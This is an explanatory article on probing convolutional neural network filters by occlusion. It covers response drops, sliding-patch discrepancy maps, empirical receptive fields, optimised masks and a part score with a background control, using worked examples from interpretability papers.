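# Probing CNN filters by occlusion to interpret semantic configurations

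## What a filter is and what occluding an image tests

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that turns an image into a list of scores, one for each class it has learned to tell apart. It passes the image through layers of small pattern-matchers called filters. Training sets the numbers inside the filters, but nobody specifies what each filter is for. Filter-level occlusion probing is a way to find out by covering part of an image, running the network again, and measuring how far a given filter's response falls. The name comes from Hong and Wang (2021), *Probing Filters to Interpret CNN Semantic Configurations by Occlusion*, which uses images of machinery, animals and clothing. They specify the visual features that characterise a class, then use occlusion to find the filters that recognise those features.

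In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball and ran the network once for each position. They recorded the total response of one filter in the last convolutional layer, the one that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. The total fell when the square covered the dog's face.

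This filter may well respond to dog faces, as the fall suggests, but a single photograph is weak evidence for that. Interpreting the fall requires knowing what the filter computes.

### From pixels to a feature map

A filter is a small grid of learned weights. At one position in the image, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, and adds a constant (the bias). The sum is large where the image contains a shape resembling the one in the filter, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). The network then shifts the grid by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. This operation is called convolution, and it produces a new grid with one number for each position, called the filter's feature map.

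Most networks then apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols, filter $k$ produces the feature map

$$A_k = \max(0,\; W_k * F + \beta_k),$$

where $W_k$ holds the weights, $\beta_k$ is the bias, $*$ stands for convolution and $F$ is whatever the layer receives. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) gives the same formula with a general function in place of the ReLU. For the first layer, $F$ is the image. For every later layer it is the stack of feature maps from the layer below, which is why inspecting the weights of a deep filter reveals so little: they are weights on other filters' outputs.

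The network that Zeiler and Fergus used has 1,376 filters across five layers. The first layer has 96 filters, each 7 pixels wide, which move 2 pixels at a time over a 224 by 224 image. The fifth layer has 256 filters, each with a 13 by 13 feature map. Between some of the layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

How much of the image can affect one number in a fifth-layer map? The region that can is the theoretical receptive field, and its width follows from the architecture alone. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives it as

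$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i ,$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window at step $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride at step $i$. In the network above, the first convolution adds 6 pixels and the pooling after it 4. The second convolution and its pooling add 16 each, and the last three convolutions add 32 each. With the initial 1, that makes 139. So every number in a fifth-layer map can depend on a square 139 pixels wide, nearly two-fifths of the image's area (a little less near the edges, where the square hangs over the border).

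An occluder wholly outside a position's receptive field cannot change the value at that position. A high value is weak evidence about its cause, because a receptive field centered on a dog's head can also include the collar, the shoulders and some of the lawn. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the pixels that substantially affect a value occupy only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field. That finding does not settle whether the head or the collar produced the value, but covering one of them might.

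### The response drop

Let $x$ be the image and $R$ the region to hide. A mask $m$ has the value 1 inside $R$ and 0 outside it, and a second image $b$, of the same size, supplies the fill. The occluded image is

$$x_R = (1 - m)\odot x + m \odot b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the region the original survives, and inside it the fill takes over. For Zeiler and Fergus's square, $b$ is plain grey. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, use an average colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the image. Their mask runs the other way, with 1 where the image stays, so anyone comparing formulas has to swap the two. The fill is meant to stand for the absence of whatever it hides, and Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, warn that users need to choose it carefully, since the measured drop depends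 on it.

A feature map is a grid, and the probe needs a single number. Write $a_k(x)$ for the response of filter $k$ to image $x$: the sum, the mean or the maximum of its feature map. The response drop is then

$$D_k(x, R) = a_k(x) - a_k(x_R),$$

and the relative drop is $D_k(x,R)/a_k(x)$. Filters differ a lot in how large their responses typically are, so the relative drop is the fairer figure for comparing them. With values taken after the ReLU it equals 1 when covering the region brings the response to zero, and 0 when covering changes nothing. It is undefined for a filter that gives no response to the intact image. For a filter that gives almost none it is close to worthless, because a tiny change can register as a 90% drop.

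The choice between sum and maximum looks like a detail, but it can reverse the conclusion. Take an invented filter whose feature map for a photograph of a dog is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 9 & 0 \\ 3 & 3 & 3 \\ 4 & 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

with the dog's head at the top and its legs at the bottom. Suppose that covering the head lowers the 9 to 3, and that covering the legs turns the bottom row to zeros.

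| Response | Intact | Head covered | Legs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 24 (drop of 20%) | 18 (drop of 40%) |
| Maximum | 9 | 4 (drop of 56%) | 9 (no drop) |

This looks mainly like a leg filter if we measure its response by the sum, but like a head filter unaffected by the legs if we use the maximum. Both figures are correct. They differ because the sum includes moderate responses at many positions, while the maximum depends only on the strongest match. Covering the head would not change the maximum if a second dog in the picture matched equally well. The mean here is the sum divided by nine, so it falls by the same percentage as the sum. Zeiler and Fergus used the sum. A report that a filter's response fell by 40% is incomplete unless it names the summary used.

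A variant in *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) sums the absolute change at every position of the feature map. If covering a part lowers the response at one position by 6 and raises it at another by 6, the drop in the summed response is 0, but the total absolute change is 12. This makes the variant good at finding regions that affect the filter's response in either direction. However, it loses the sign of the change, which matters because covering something can raise a response.

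*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. A filter can receive positive input from one filter in the layer below and negative input from another. If the negative input comes from a filter that responds to snouts, then a snout in the image lowers the response, covering it raises the response, and $D_k$ is negative. In the paper's example, an image classifier treats the lack of another breed's snout as evidence for "Irish setter". The paper finds that such relationships are common, but the ReLU can hide them. Suppose the weighted sum at some position is −5 with the snout visible and −1 with the snout covered. After the ReLU both values are zero, so covering the snout appears to have no effect. Reading the values before the ReLU avoids this problem, but the relative drop then no longer has a clear scale, because the starting value may be negative.

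### Three experiments that are easy to confuse

As the grey square moved, Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct class. For the Pomeranian, this probability also fell when the square covered the face, and with the ball still visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". The fall in the filter's response and the fall in the class probability are separate findings. A related experiment disables the filter and leaves the image unchanged.

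| Experiment | What the experimenter changes | What the experimenter reads | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-score occlusion | A region of the image | The class score | Does the network's output for this class depend on this region? |
| Filter occlusion | A region of the image | One filter's response | Does this filter's response depend on this region? |
| Filter ablation | The filter, forced to output zero | The class score, or accuracy on the class | Does the output for this class depend on this filter? |

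Captum, the software library that Kokhlikyan and colleagues describe, divides its methods the same way. Its *Algorithm Descriptions* list them as primary, neuron and layer attribution, in the order of the table. Despite its name, the library's "Neuron Feature Ablation" belongs with filter occlusion, because it replaces part of the input and measures the change in a neuron (one of the network's internal values). Some experiments fall between the table's rows. *ConceptFlow* (2025) reports that masking the main object in a picture of a seal significantly lowered a score for the concept "is seal", which is computed from the filters.

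Two more photographs from Zeiler and Fergus show why the rows need separate answers. In a picture labeled "car wheel", the strongest fifth-layer feature map responded to the lettering on the car, while the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture of an Afghan hound among other objects, the strongest map responded to faces, while the probability depended on the dog. Someone who ran only filter occlusion on the car picture could correctly report that a prominent filter responded to text, but would be wrong to conclude that the text was the reason for the network's answer.

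Filter ablation can give strong evidence that a network depends on certain filters, but the resulting accuracy figures don't show what those filters respond to. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) disabled filters in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer, they removed the four that mattered most for ski resorts. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the top twenty lowered it to 53.5%, but accuracy over all the classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports a similar pattern for single filters, with little loss overall and significant losses for some classes. To match the four ski resort filters to snow,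 mountains, houses and trees, Bau and colleagues compared feature maps with the outlines of objects in the images.

Positive results in all three experiments also don't establish that part of an image affects the score through a particular filter. Suppose that covering a dog's head lowers both the "dog" score and the response of filter 40, and that disabling filter 40 also lowers the "dog" score. The head may still affect the score entirely through other filters. Filter 40 may respond to fur as well as heads, and the later layers may use only its response to fur.

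### Parts and configurations

The region $R$ can be any part of the image. A grey square is convenient, but knowing that a filter depends on pixels 80 to 120 does little to interpret the filter. The probe gives readable results when $R$ is a semantic part, such as a wheel or a leg. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) defines semantic parts as "object regions interpretable by humans".

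That definition depends on people, not on what the network learned. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) observe in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* that the mouth, eyes and nose seem to be the meaningful parts of a face because they have functions and names, but that the parts useful for recognition might be different. For example, the response of a filter that detects the line where an ear meets the background could drop modestly when the ear is occluded and also when the head is, without clearly matching either part.

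A semantic configuration is the set of semantic parts that characterises a class, but the phrase has two senses. It can mean a list of parts, such as a dog's head, ears, four legs and tail, or it can mean those parts in a particular arrangement, with the head at one end of the body and the tail at the other. Zhou and colleagues make this distinction for scenes, which they take to be defined by the objects present and, to a lesser degree, by where those objects are. A bedroom is still a bedroom if the lamp is moved to the other side, but arrangement matters more for most kinds of object. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues mean the arrangement when they write that the configuration of parts carries information about an object's aspect, which is roughly the side from which one sees it.

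Response drops mainly provide evidence about a semantic configuration as a list of parts, rather than as an arrangement of them. Summing a feature map or taking its maximum discards the position of the response. If a dog's head is pasted where its tail should be, the maximum for a head filter may barely change, unless the filter's wide receptive field was also responding to the neck and shoulders. Hong and Wang's procedure matches filters to the specified features of a class, so it fits the list sense most naturally. Testing arrangement would require images in which every part is present but some are in the wrong place.

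## Mapping the image regions that drive a filter

Covering a dog's head tests a guess that the head matters to the filter. If the guess is wrong, the experimenter learns only that the filter depends on something else. A sliding occluder requires no such guess because it covers every part of the image in turn. This produces a map of where covering the image changes the filter's response, which a person can compare with the positions of the head, legs and lawn.

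### The sliding occluder, step by step

1. Choose a filter $k$ and an image $x$. Run the network on $x$ and record the response $a_k(x)$.
2. Place a square patch of width $w$ over the top left corner of the image and fill it with grey, noise or whatever fill the experiment uses.
3. Run the network on the occluded image and record the response drop.
4. Move the patch by $s$ pixels and repeat until it has visited every position.
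5. Draw the drops as a grid with one cell for each patch position. This grid is the discrepancy map.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines the same calculation for a model's prediction, subtracting the prediction with one patch replaced from the prediction for the intact image. Using a filter's response instead of the prediction turns this calculation into a filter probe.

Enlarging the feature map to the size of the image takes much less computation than occlusion, because it needs only one run of the network. But the enlarged map shows where the filter responds, and the cause of the response may lie elsewhere. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes an example from a vision transformer, where every patch of the image can influence the representation of every other patch. A feature labeled "Despair" was most active on a patch of background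 floor, but the activity was caused by a spill of pills. (The paper traced the cause by passing relevance scores backwards through the network, without covering anything.) In a CNN, the receptive field limits how far apart the response and its cause can be, but a field 139 pixels wide still leaves plenty of room for error.

### Cost and resolution

On an image $W$ pixels wide, the patch has

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{W-w}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

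positions along each side, so the map takes $n^2$ runs of the network (forward passes), plus one for the intact image. For an image 224 pixels wide:

| Patch width | Step | Positions per side | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 214 | 45,796 |
| 11 | 3 | 72 | 5,184 |
| 11 | 11 | 20 | 400 |
| 50 | 3 | 59 | 3,481 |

Halving the step roughly quadruples the computation. But each pass gives the responses of every filter, so mapping all 256 filters of a layer takes no more passes than mapping one, as long as they use the same image. Each pass can also stop at the chosen filter's layer, because the layers above it don't affect the filter's response.

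Fu (2022) uses this shortcut and one more in a Python script that adapts the discrepancy maps of Zhou and colleagues. The script reads the filter's value at a single position of the feature map instead of a sum or maximum, so it can skip every patch outside that position's receptive field. With the 139-pixel field, an 11-pixel patch and a step of 3, that would leave 1,849 of the 5,184 patch positions.

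Patch width is harder to choose than the step because it changes what the experiment tests. Suppose a dog's head is 50 pixels wide. A patch 11 pixels wide hides about 5% of it, perhaps an eye or the tip of the nose, and a filter that responds to whole heads may barely react. The map will then look flat even though the filter depends on the head. A 50-pixel patch can hide the whole head and produce a large drop, but it also hides some of the collar, and moving it a few pixels produces nearly the same drop. Small patches are good for locating small details but poor for measuring dependence on large parts. It is sensible to run at least two sizes and distrust any feature of the map that appears at only one of them.

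The way changes in response are drawn on the map also affects its resolution. Fu's script first added each change to the whole area of the patch. According to the script's notes, a Dr. Bair pointed out that this blurred the map just as smoothing it with a square of the patch's size would, and suggested marking only the patch's centre, which the revised script does. To map a class probability, *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) moves a 5 by 5 window one pixel at a time and gives each pixel the average drop over all the windows that contain it. This also blurs the map, but the window is so small that the blur hardly matters. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) replaces the hard-edged square with a soft spot that fades outwards, and shares each change among the pixels according to how strongly the spot covered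 them. Its map concerns a model's whole representation of an image, but the same drawing rule would work for one filter.

Covering one patch at a time can miss regions that drive a filter, whatever the patch width or step. Suppose a filter responds only to eyes, and its response is summarised by its maximum. If a photograph shows a face with two eyes that activate the filter equally, covering either one leaves the maximum unchanged, so the map is blank at both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this limitation in terms of Shapley values, which share credit by averaging a part's contribution over every combination of the other parts. Sliding occlusion measures a part's contribution only when everything else is visible.

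### Zeiler and Fergus's three photographs

Zeiler and Fergus slid their grey square to test whether the classifier located the object or relied on its surroundings. They also recorded one filter's total response at the same time, to check the pictures produced by their main tool, the deconvolutional network. This tool passes one strong value from a feature map back through the layers to produce a picture of the pattern that caused it. If the picture shows a dog's face, covering the face should lower the filter's response. They report a strong drop whenever the square covered the region shown in the picture, and they take this to validate the pictures elsewhere in the paper.

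Comparing occlusion with the deconvolutional network is a reasonable check because the two methods can fail in different ways. The deconvolutional network relies on approximations in the backward pass, and occlusion doesn't use them. But the evidence consists of three photographs, and the paper doesn't give the width of the occluding square or its step size.

The strongest filter in the last convolutional layer does not always follow the region on which the class score depends most. In the car photograph, the filter followed the lettering, while the classifier depended most on the wheel. We can't estimate from three chosen examples how often this happens, or how many of the layer's 256 filters follow something a person could name. Even if the photographs had been drawn at random and only half of all filters followed a nameable thing, all three filters in the examples would do so one time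 in eight.

For each photograph, Zeiler and Fergus chose the filter that responded most strongly before any part of the image was covered. Because its response started unusually high, some drop was likely wherever the square hid something the filter used. But this selection doesn't explain why the drop was concentrated over the dog's face, so the location of the drop is more informative than the fact that one occurred.

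### From single maps to a typical receptive field

Zhou and colleagues extended the sliding-patch method to whole layers. They studied two networks with the same architecture. ImageNet-CNN was trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly of objects, and Places-CNN on 2.4 million photographs in 205 classes of scene. For each filter, which they call a unit, they searched 200,000 images, about half of scenes and half of objects, for those that produced the highest response.

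They then made about 5,000 copies of each of these top images and covered a different place in each copy with an 11 by 11 patch of random values, on a grid with a step of 3 pixels. The change in the filter's response at each place gave one discrepancy map per image. With ten images per filter, as in their illustration, mapping all 256 filters of the last layer would take about 12.8 million forward passes if no two filters shared an image.

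Maps from different photographs don't line up, since a dog's head may be on the left in one and on the right in another. Zhou and colleagues therefore shifted each map so that its centre fell on the position where the filter had responded most strongly. Averaging the shifted maps keeps what the images have in common around that position, such as a head, and washes out whatever happened to surround it. The result is an empirical receptive field, the region that measurably affects the filter. They treated it as a square and compared its width, in pixels, with the width that follows from the architecture:

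| Layer | Theoretical | Places-CNN | ImageNet-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

"Conv" marks a convolutional layer and "pool" a layer read after pooling. At pool1 the empirical and theoretical fields are nearly the same width. At pool5 the empirical field of Places-CNN is 37% as wide as the theoretical one and covers about 14% of its area. The smaller field makes filters easier to interpret, because a region 72 pixels wide might hold a head or a lamp, while one 195 pixels wide holds most of the photograph. The two networks had learned different tasks but gave almost identical widths, which suggests that the architecture influences field size more than the training images do.

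The widths are approximate. A discrepancy map usually fades out gradually, so its width depends on where one draws the edge, and Zhou and colleagues don't give their cut-off. They also used the same 11-pixel patch at every depth. It covers a third of the theoretical field at pool1 but only 0.3% at pool5, where hiding so little near the edge of the field may cause a change too small to detect, so some of the apparent shrinkage could come from the patch. Fu's script avoids this problem by making the patch about a tenth as wide as the theoretical field. The shifting step causes an error in the opposite direction. Neighbouring positions in the pool5 map are 32 pixels apart in the image, so the maps line up only roughly, and averaging them spreads the region out. I expect the broad pattern to hold despite both errors, particularly as it agrees with Luo and colleagues' result.

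### Asking people what the regions have in common

An empirical receptive field shows the size and shape of the region a filter responds to, but not what the filter detects. To describe what each filter detects, Zhou and colleagues used the fields to cut out the region of each top image that activated the filter. They showed 60 of these cut-outs per filter to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

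The worker first typed a free-form name for what the cut-outs had in common, then marked any cut-outs that didn't fit the name. Finally, the worker assigned the name to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, textures, surfaces, object parts, objects, or whole scenes. Three of the images were catch images with strongly negative scores for the filter, and workers had to reject all three before they could submit the task.

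A filter's precision is the percentage of its images that fit the name it was given. One pool5 filter in Places-CNN was named "legs" with a precision of 96%, and another "lamps" with 84%. Zhou and colleagues set a threshold of 75%, which around 60% of the filters in each layer met. Among these, names for colours and simple elements were more common in the early layers, and names for objects and scenes in the later ones. Places-CNN had more object filters than ImageNet-CNN, although it was trained without object labels. Fifteen of its pool5 filters detected buildings, and six each detected a different type of lamp. Filters for object parts were more common in ImageNet-CNN, peaking around conv4.

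A filter can miss the precision threshold and still be readable. "Pool table" failed at 70%, and "shrubs" failed at 54%. Broad names also pass more easily. If the cut-outs show 40 dogs and 20 cats, "dog" scores 67% and fails, while "animal" scores 100%. The worker who chose the name also judged which images fitted it, so precision measures how well one person could describe a set of pictures. Zhou and colleagues' catch images guard against careless clicking but not vague descriptions.

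The cut-outs also have a weakness, because they hide the surroundings from the worker even though the filter received the whole image. If a "lamp" filter's response also depended on the ceiling above the lamp, 60 cut-outs of lamps would not show this. The discrepancy maps could reveal the dependence if someone checks them again after the filter is named.

### What top images leave out

The 60 most strongly activating images from a pool of 200,000 are the top 0.03%. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) points out that if such images all contain both a cat and a basketball, nobody can tell whether the network responds to the cat, the ball or both. Occlusion helps because the cat and the ball can be covered separately.

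Occlusion doesn't show how a filter responds to images outside the selected set. For example, a filter might have a maximum response of about 9 on its 60 top images, all of them dog heads, and about 5 on several thousand photographs of teapots. Every discrepancy map would point to dog heads, and every worker would type "dog head". But the later layers of the network still receive the 5s, and in ordinary use they may receive them far more often than the 9s, so the label would be a badly incomplete description of the filter even though it is correct for the top images.

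Selecting extreme images also inflates the response drops. An image ranks at the top because it combines many features that excite the filter, such as a head of the preferred size, angle and lighting, and perhaps grass behind it. Most changes to such an image lower the response. In a more ordinary photograph, removing the head might lower the response much less, or the filter might have been responding to the grass instead. A 60% drop on top images is therefore a poor estimate of the drop on images in general.

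A filter named after the object in the images that activate it most strongly can still be a poor detector of that object. Zhou and colleagues tested pool5 filters of Places-CNN on a different collection, the SUN database, where people had outlined the objects in 8,220 images. They computed average precision, a score that falls both when a filter misses its object and when it responds to something else. Among the eight objects they print as examples, the score was 81.1% for beds, but 36.2% for sofas and 12.7% for wardrobes.

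The obvious correction is to sample and map images from the whole range of responses, including the middle. Fu's script does part of this by running the occluders on the image patches with the lowest responses as well as the highest, but it omits the middle of the range, where the imaginary teapots are.

### Letting the mask find its own shape

A fixed patch makes the experimenter choose a size, and it misses anything that only shows when two places disappear together. Fong and Vedaldi replaced it with a mask that an optimisation procedure shapes for each image. With the mask $m$ equal to 1 where it hides the image completely, and $x_m$ for the image after masking, their "deletion game" is

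$$\min_{m}\; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 + f_c(x_m),$$

where $f_c$ is the score for class $c$ and $\lVert m \rVert_1$ adds up the mask's values, so that it measures how much of the image the mask hides. The second term rewards the mask for lowering the score, the first charges it for area, and $\lambda$ sets the price. The "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is hidden.

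The deletion and preservation games can give different answers, as they do for the face with two eyes when the maximum response of the eye filter replaces $f_c$. Either eye alone is enough to keep the response up, which is why the sliding patch found neither. The deletion mask therefore has to cover both eyes, while the preservation mask needs to keep only one.

Fong and Vedaldi solve the problem by gradient descent, which adjusts all the mask's values a little at each of 300 steps. Without further constraints, the mask can disrupt the network without hiding the relevant object. In one photograph it developed structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it made sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting a pole. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi shift the image at random by a few pixels during the search, penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values, and compute the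 mask on a 28 by 28 grid before enlarging it by a factor of eight. Like the patch width discussed earlier, the coarse grid limits how small a detail the map can isolate.

On average, the masks produced smaller boxes than the other methods tested for the same suppression of the class score. When used to draw boxes around objects in about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the masks had error rates of 43% to 44%, compared with 49% to 51% for occlusion with a sliding patch. But sliding occlusion did better on a pointing test, which measures whether the map's highest point lies on the right object, scoring 44.5% to the masks' 37.5%.

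Neither comparison is quite fair to a method designed to find minimal evidence. In a picture labeled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and covering the spoon by hand lowered the score more than covering the jar. A test based on object outlines would count the spoon as a mistake, although the mask correctly showed that the network relied more on the spoon. These results also all concern class scores, so they don't show which method works better for filters.

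### Masks and optimised images for a single filter

In principle, adapting the method to filters only requires replacing $f_c(x_m)$ with $a_k(x_m)$, but the scale of the responses complicates the choice of the penalty $\lambda$. A class probability always lies between 0 and 1, whereas one filter's response may be around 3 and another's around 300. The same $\lambda$ would give the first filter a tiny mask and the second a huge one, so differences between the masks would reflect how strong the penalty is relative to each filter's response. Dividing each response by its value on the intact image helps.

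*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) fixes the area of the visible region at, say, 5%, 10% or 20% of the image and looks for the region of that size that gives the highest response. It then reports the smallest area at which the response reaches a chosen threshold, such as its value for the intact image. Fixing the area removes the need to trade it off against the response and makes filters with different scales easier to compare.

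Their definition explicitly allows the response to be a value inside the network, but their experiments with image masks use class scores. When they turn to an inner layer, they mask whole feature maps instead of image regions, which is a form of filter ablation. In 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, enlarging the visible region, up to the threshold area, did not lower the best class score it could reach. I'd be wary of assuming the same for filters, because revealing a part that gives a filter negative input lowers its response.

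Optimised masks also take more compute than the sliding patch when six or more filters are mapped on the same image. By the usual rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so optimising a mask for 300 steps takes about as much as 900 forward passes. For a single filter, that is less than the 5,184 passes of the sliding patch, but each filter needs its own mask, while the same patch passes can be used for every filter.

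A mask, however well optimised, also cannot show which property of a region drives a filter. A filter might respond to an orange ball because it is orange or because it is round, and covering the ball removes both. Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding of Kernels in CNN Models by Suppressing Irrelevant Visual Features*, address this by changing the image itself. (A kernel is a filter.) Starting from a photograph, they search for a new image that reproduces the chosen filter's feature map while driving every other feature map in the layer towards zero. If the other filters encode roundness, the optimised image should lose the roundness and keep the orange. For one filter, the optimised images kept orange areas across several photographs and a synthetic colour chart. For two filters with almost identical feature maps on one photograph, the method produced clearly different images.

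They tested the procedure on VGG16, a standard 16-layer classifier, with four filters from each of five depths and 180 images per filter. They measured structural similarity, which equals 1 when two feature maps are identical. The optimised images reproduced the chosen filter's map with an average similarity between 0.77 and 0.92, depending on depth, while none of three methods that trace a response back through the network exceeded 0.58. This comparison favours the procedure because it is built to reproduce the feature map and the other three methods aren't. Suppressing the other filters seems to work as intended. Without suppression, their remaining activity, measured as error, rose from 0.25 to 2.66.

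The method assumes that every irrelevant feature activates some other filter in the layer. A feature that activates none of them isn't suppressed, though a separate penalty on pixel values may remove it. I worry more about features that activate several filters. If two filters both respond to snouts, the method penalizes snouts even when the chosen filter depends on them, and the search may settle on some stranger pattern that excites only one of the two. Zhuang and colleagues also found that varying the weight on the pixel penalty gave visibly different images with almost the same feature map. They leave open which of those images, or which part of them, describes the filter.

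Most recent mask methods still explain a model's outputs. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) hides the parts of an image or text that the model doesn't treat as evidence for a given class. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) is better suited to probing filters, because its mask preserves a target representation that the user chooses in advance, and a filter's feature map seems a natural choice. The method fills the hidden area with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image.

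*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) studies hidden convolutional filters in a ResNet50 (a 50-layer network) trained to withstand small deliberate distortions. For each filter, it runs ten searches from different random starts for images that look different from a reference image but produce a similar response. The differences between solutions, which were a problem for Zhuang and colleagues, are the finding here. Across the runs, the images show the region to which the filter is most sensitive, and the variation inside that region shows which transformations the filter tolerates.

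## From occluded parts to labelled filters

A person still has to compare each discrepancy map with its photograph before labelling the filter "head" or "lawn". Mapping the 256 filters of one layer on ten photographs produces 2,560 maps to compare. Ready-made software, such as MathWorks' MATLAB function *occlusionSensitivity*, produces the map for a chosen filter but doesn't name what the mask covered.

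Covering named parts labels each drop in a filter's response with the part that was hidden. A person marks the head, torso and legs in a photograph, and the network runs once with each part covered, giving three labelled drops per filter. Including the intact image, this takes four forward passes, compared with 5,184 for an 11-pixel patch moving in steps of 3. The drawback is that the experimenter has to decide beforehand which parts to cover. If a filter responds to collars but "collar" isn't on the list, the patch over the head will probably hide some of the collar, so the filter will look like a weak head filter.

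### Hong and Wang's three steps

The abstract of Hong and Wang's paper describes a procedure with three steps, which they applied to images of mechanical equipment, animals and clothing.

1. Define the visual semantic configuration of a class.
2. Cover the specified features and look for candidate filters whose activations are related to them.
3. Use "lightweight occlusion annotation" and a scoring mechanism to select the filters that recognise the features.

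The first step is to list the subject's parts before consulting the network, and this list limits what the other two steps can find. For dogs, the list might be head, torso, legs and tail. Listing only "head" won't show whether a filter responds to ears or to snouts, but listing them separately means placing more patches. Some subjects are harder to divide into parts than others. Almost anyone can mark a dog's head, but it may take an engineer to say which parts distinguish two kinds of pump. On a shirt, there is often no obvious line between the sleeve and the shoulder.

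The abstract's wording suggests a reason for having both a second and a third step. Candidate filters have activations "related to" a feature, while the final filters "recognize" it. A filter whose response falls by 60% when the head is covered is related to the head in this sense. But if its response also falls by 60% when a patch covers the legs or the lawn, it would be a mistake to call it a head filter. A quick first pass can discard the filters that don't react to the head at all, leaving fewer to examine carefully.

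"Lightweight" presumably means that annotators only have to cover the part, for example by putting a patch over the wheel in a set of images, instead of tracing its outline or describing every filter. The abstract reports good performance in qualitative and quantitative tests of interpretability, but it gives no figures and doesn't specify the network, layer or scoring formula. The score below is therefore a generic illustration of how such a procedure can work, not Hong and Wang's own formula.

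### A part score, with a control

A hypothetical filter has a response of 10 to a photograph of a dog. We assume for now that the dog's head, torso and legs are equally large. The experimenter covers each of these three parts in turn, then a patch of background of the same area.

| Covered region | Response | Relative drop | Drop minus background drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | – | – |
| Head | 2 | 80% | 65% |
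| Torso | 9 | 10% | −5% |
| Legs | 9.5 | 5% | −10% |
| Background | 8.5 | 15% | 0% |

In the last row, covering a patch of lawn lowers the filter's response by more than covering the torso does, so the torso's 10% is no evidence that the filter responds to torsos. The head's 80% is also too high an estimate, since about 15 points of it might have come from covering anything.

Covering the background might lower the response because the patch adds edges and a flat area that weren't in the photograph, and these can disturb filters in the earlier layers. The filter's receptive field may also include some lawn. Subtracting the background drop removes the effects that the two occlusions share.

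Write $R_{i,p}$ for the region of part $p$ in photograph $i$, and $B_{i,p}$ for a background region of equal area. With $D_k$ for the response drop of filter $k$ and $a_k$ for its response, as before, the score over $N$ photographs is

$$S_k(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{D_k(x_i, R_{i,p}) - D_k(x_i, B_{i,p})}{a_k(x_i)} .$$

The intact response cancels out of the numerator and remains only in the denominator. The numerator is then the response with the background covered minus the response with the part covered. For the head, this gives (8.5 − 2)/10, or 65%.

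The position of the control matters as much as its size. If the response is the maximum of the feature map, a control patch in a far corner of the photograph may lie outside the receptive field of the strongest match. Covering it then doesn't change the response, so subtracting its drop of zero corrects nothing. A better control is about as far from the strongest match as the part is. This may be difficult for the head, because the strongest match is probably on the head and even the background beside it is farther away.

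Subtracting the drop from covering the lawn can also hide part of what a filter responds to. If a filter responds to a dog's head against grass, its response depends partly on the grass. It's safer to report both drops alongside their difference. The negative scores for the torso and legs need similar care. They mean only that these parts mattered less than the lawn in one photograph, and they don't show that torsos suppress the filter.

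### Averaging over photographs

One photograph can mislead for many reasons, such as an unusual pose or a dark background, so the score averages over several. Here is the same filter on four photographs of dogs, with the head visible in each:

| Photograph | Intact | Head covered | Background covered | Head score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8.5 | 65% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 7.6 | 70% |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 11.4 | 45% |
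| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −40% |

The average is 35%, but it would be 60% without the fourth photograph. Relative drops are unreliable when the intact response is tiny, and a difference of 0.2 in the fourth photograph affects the average about as much as a difference of several points in the others.

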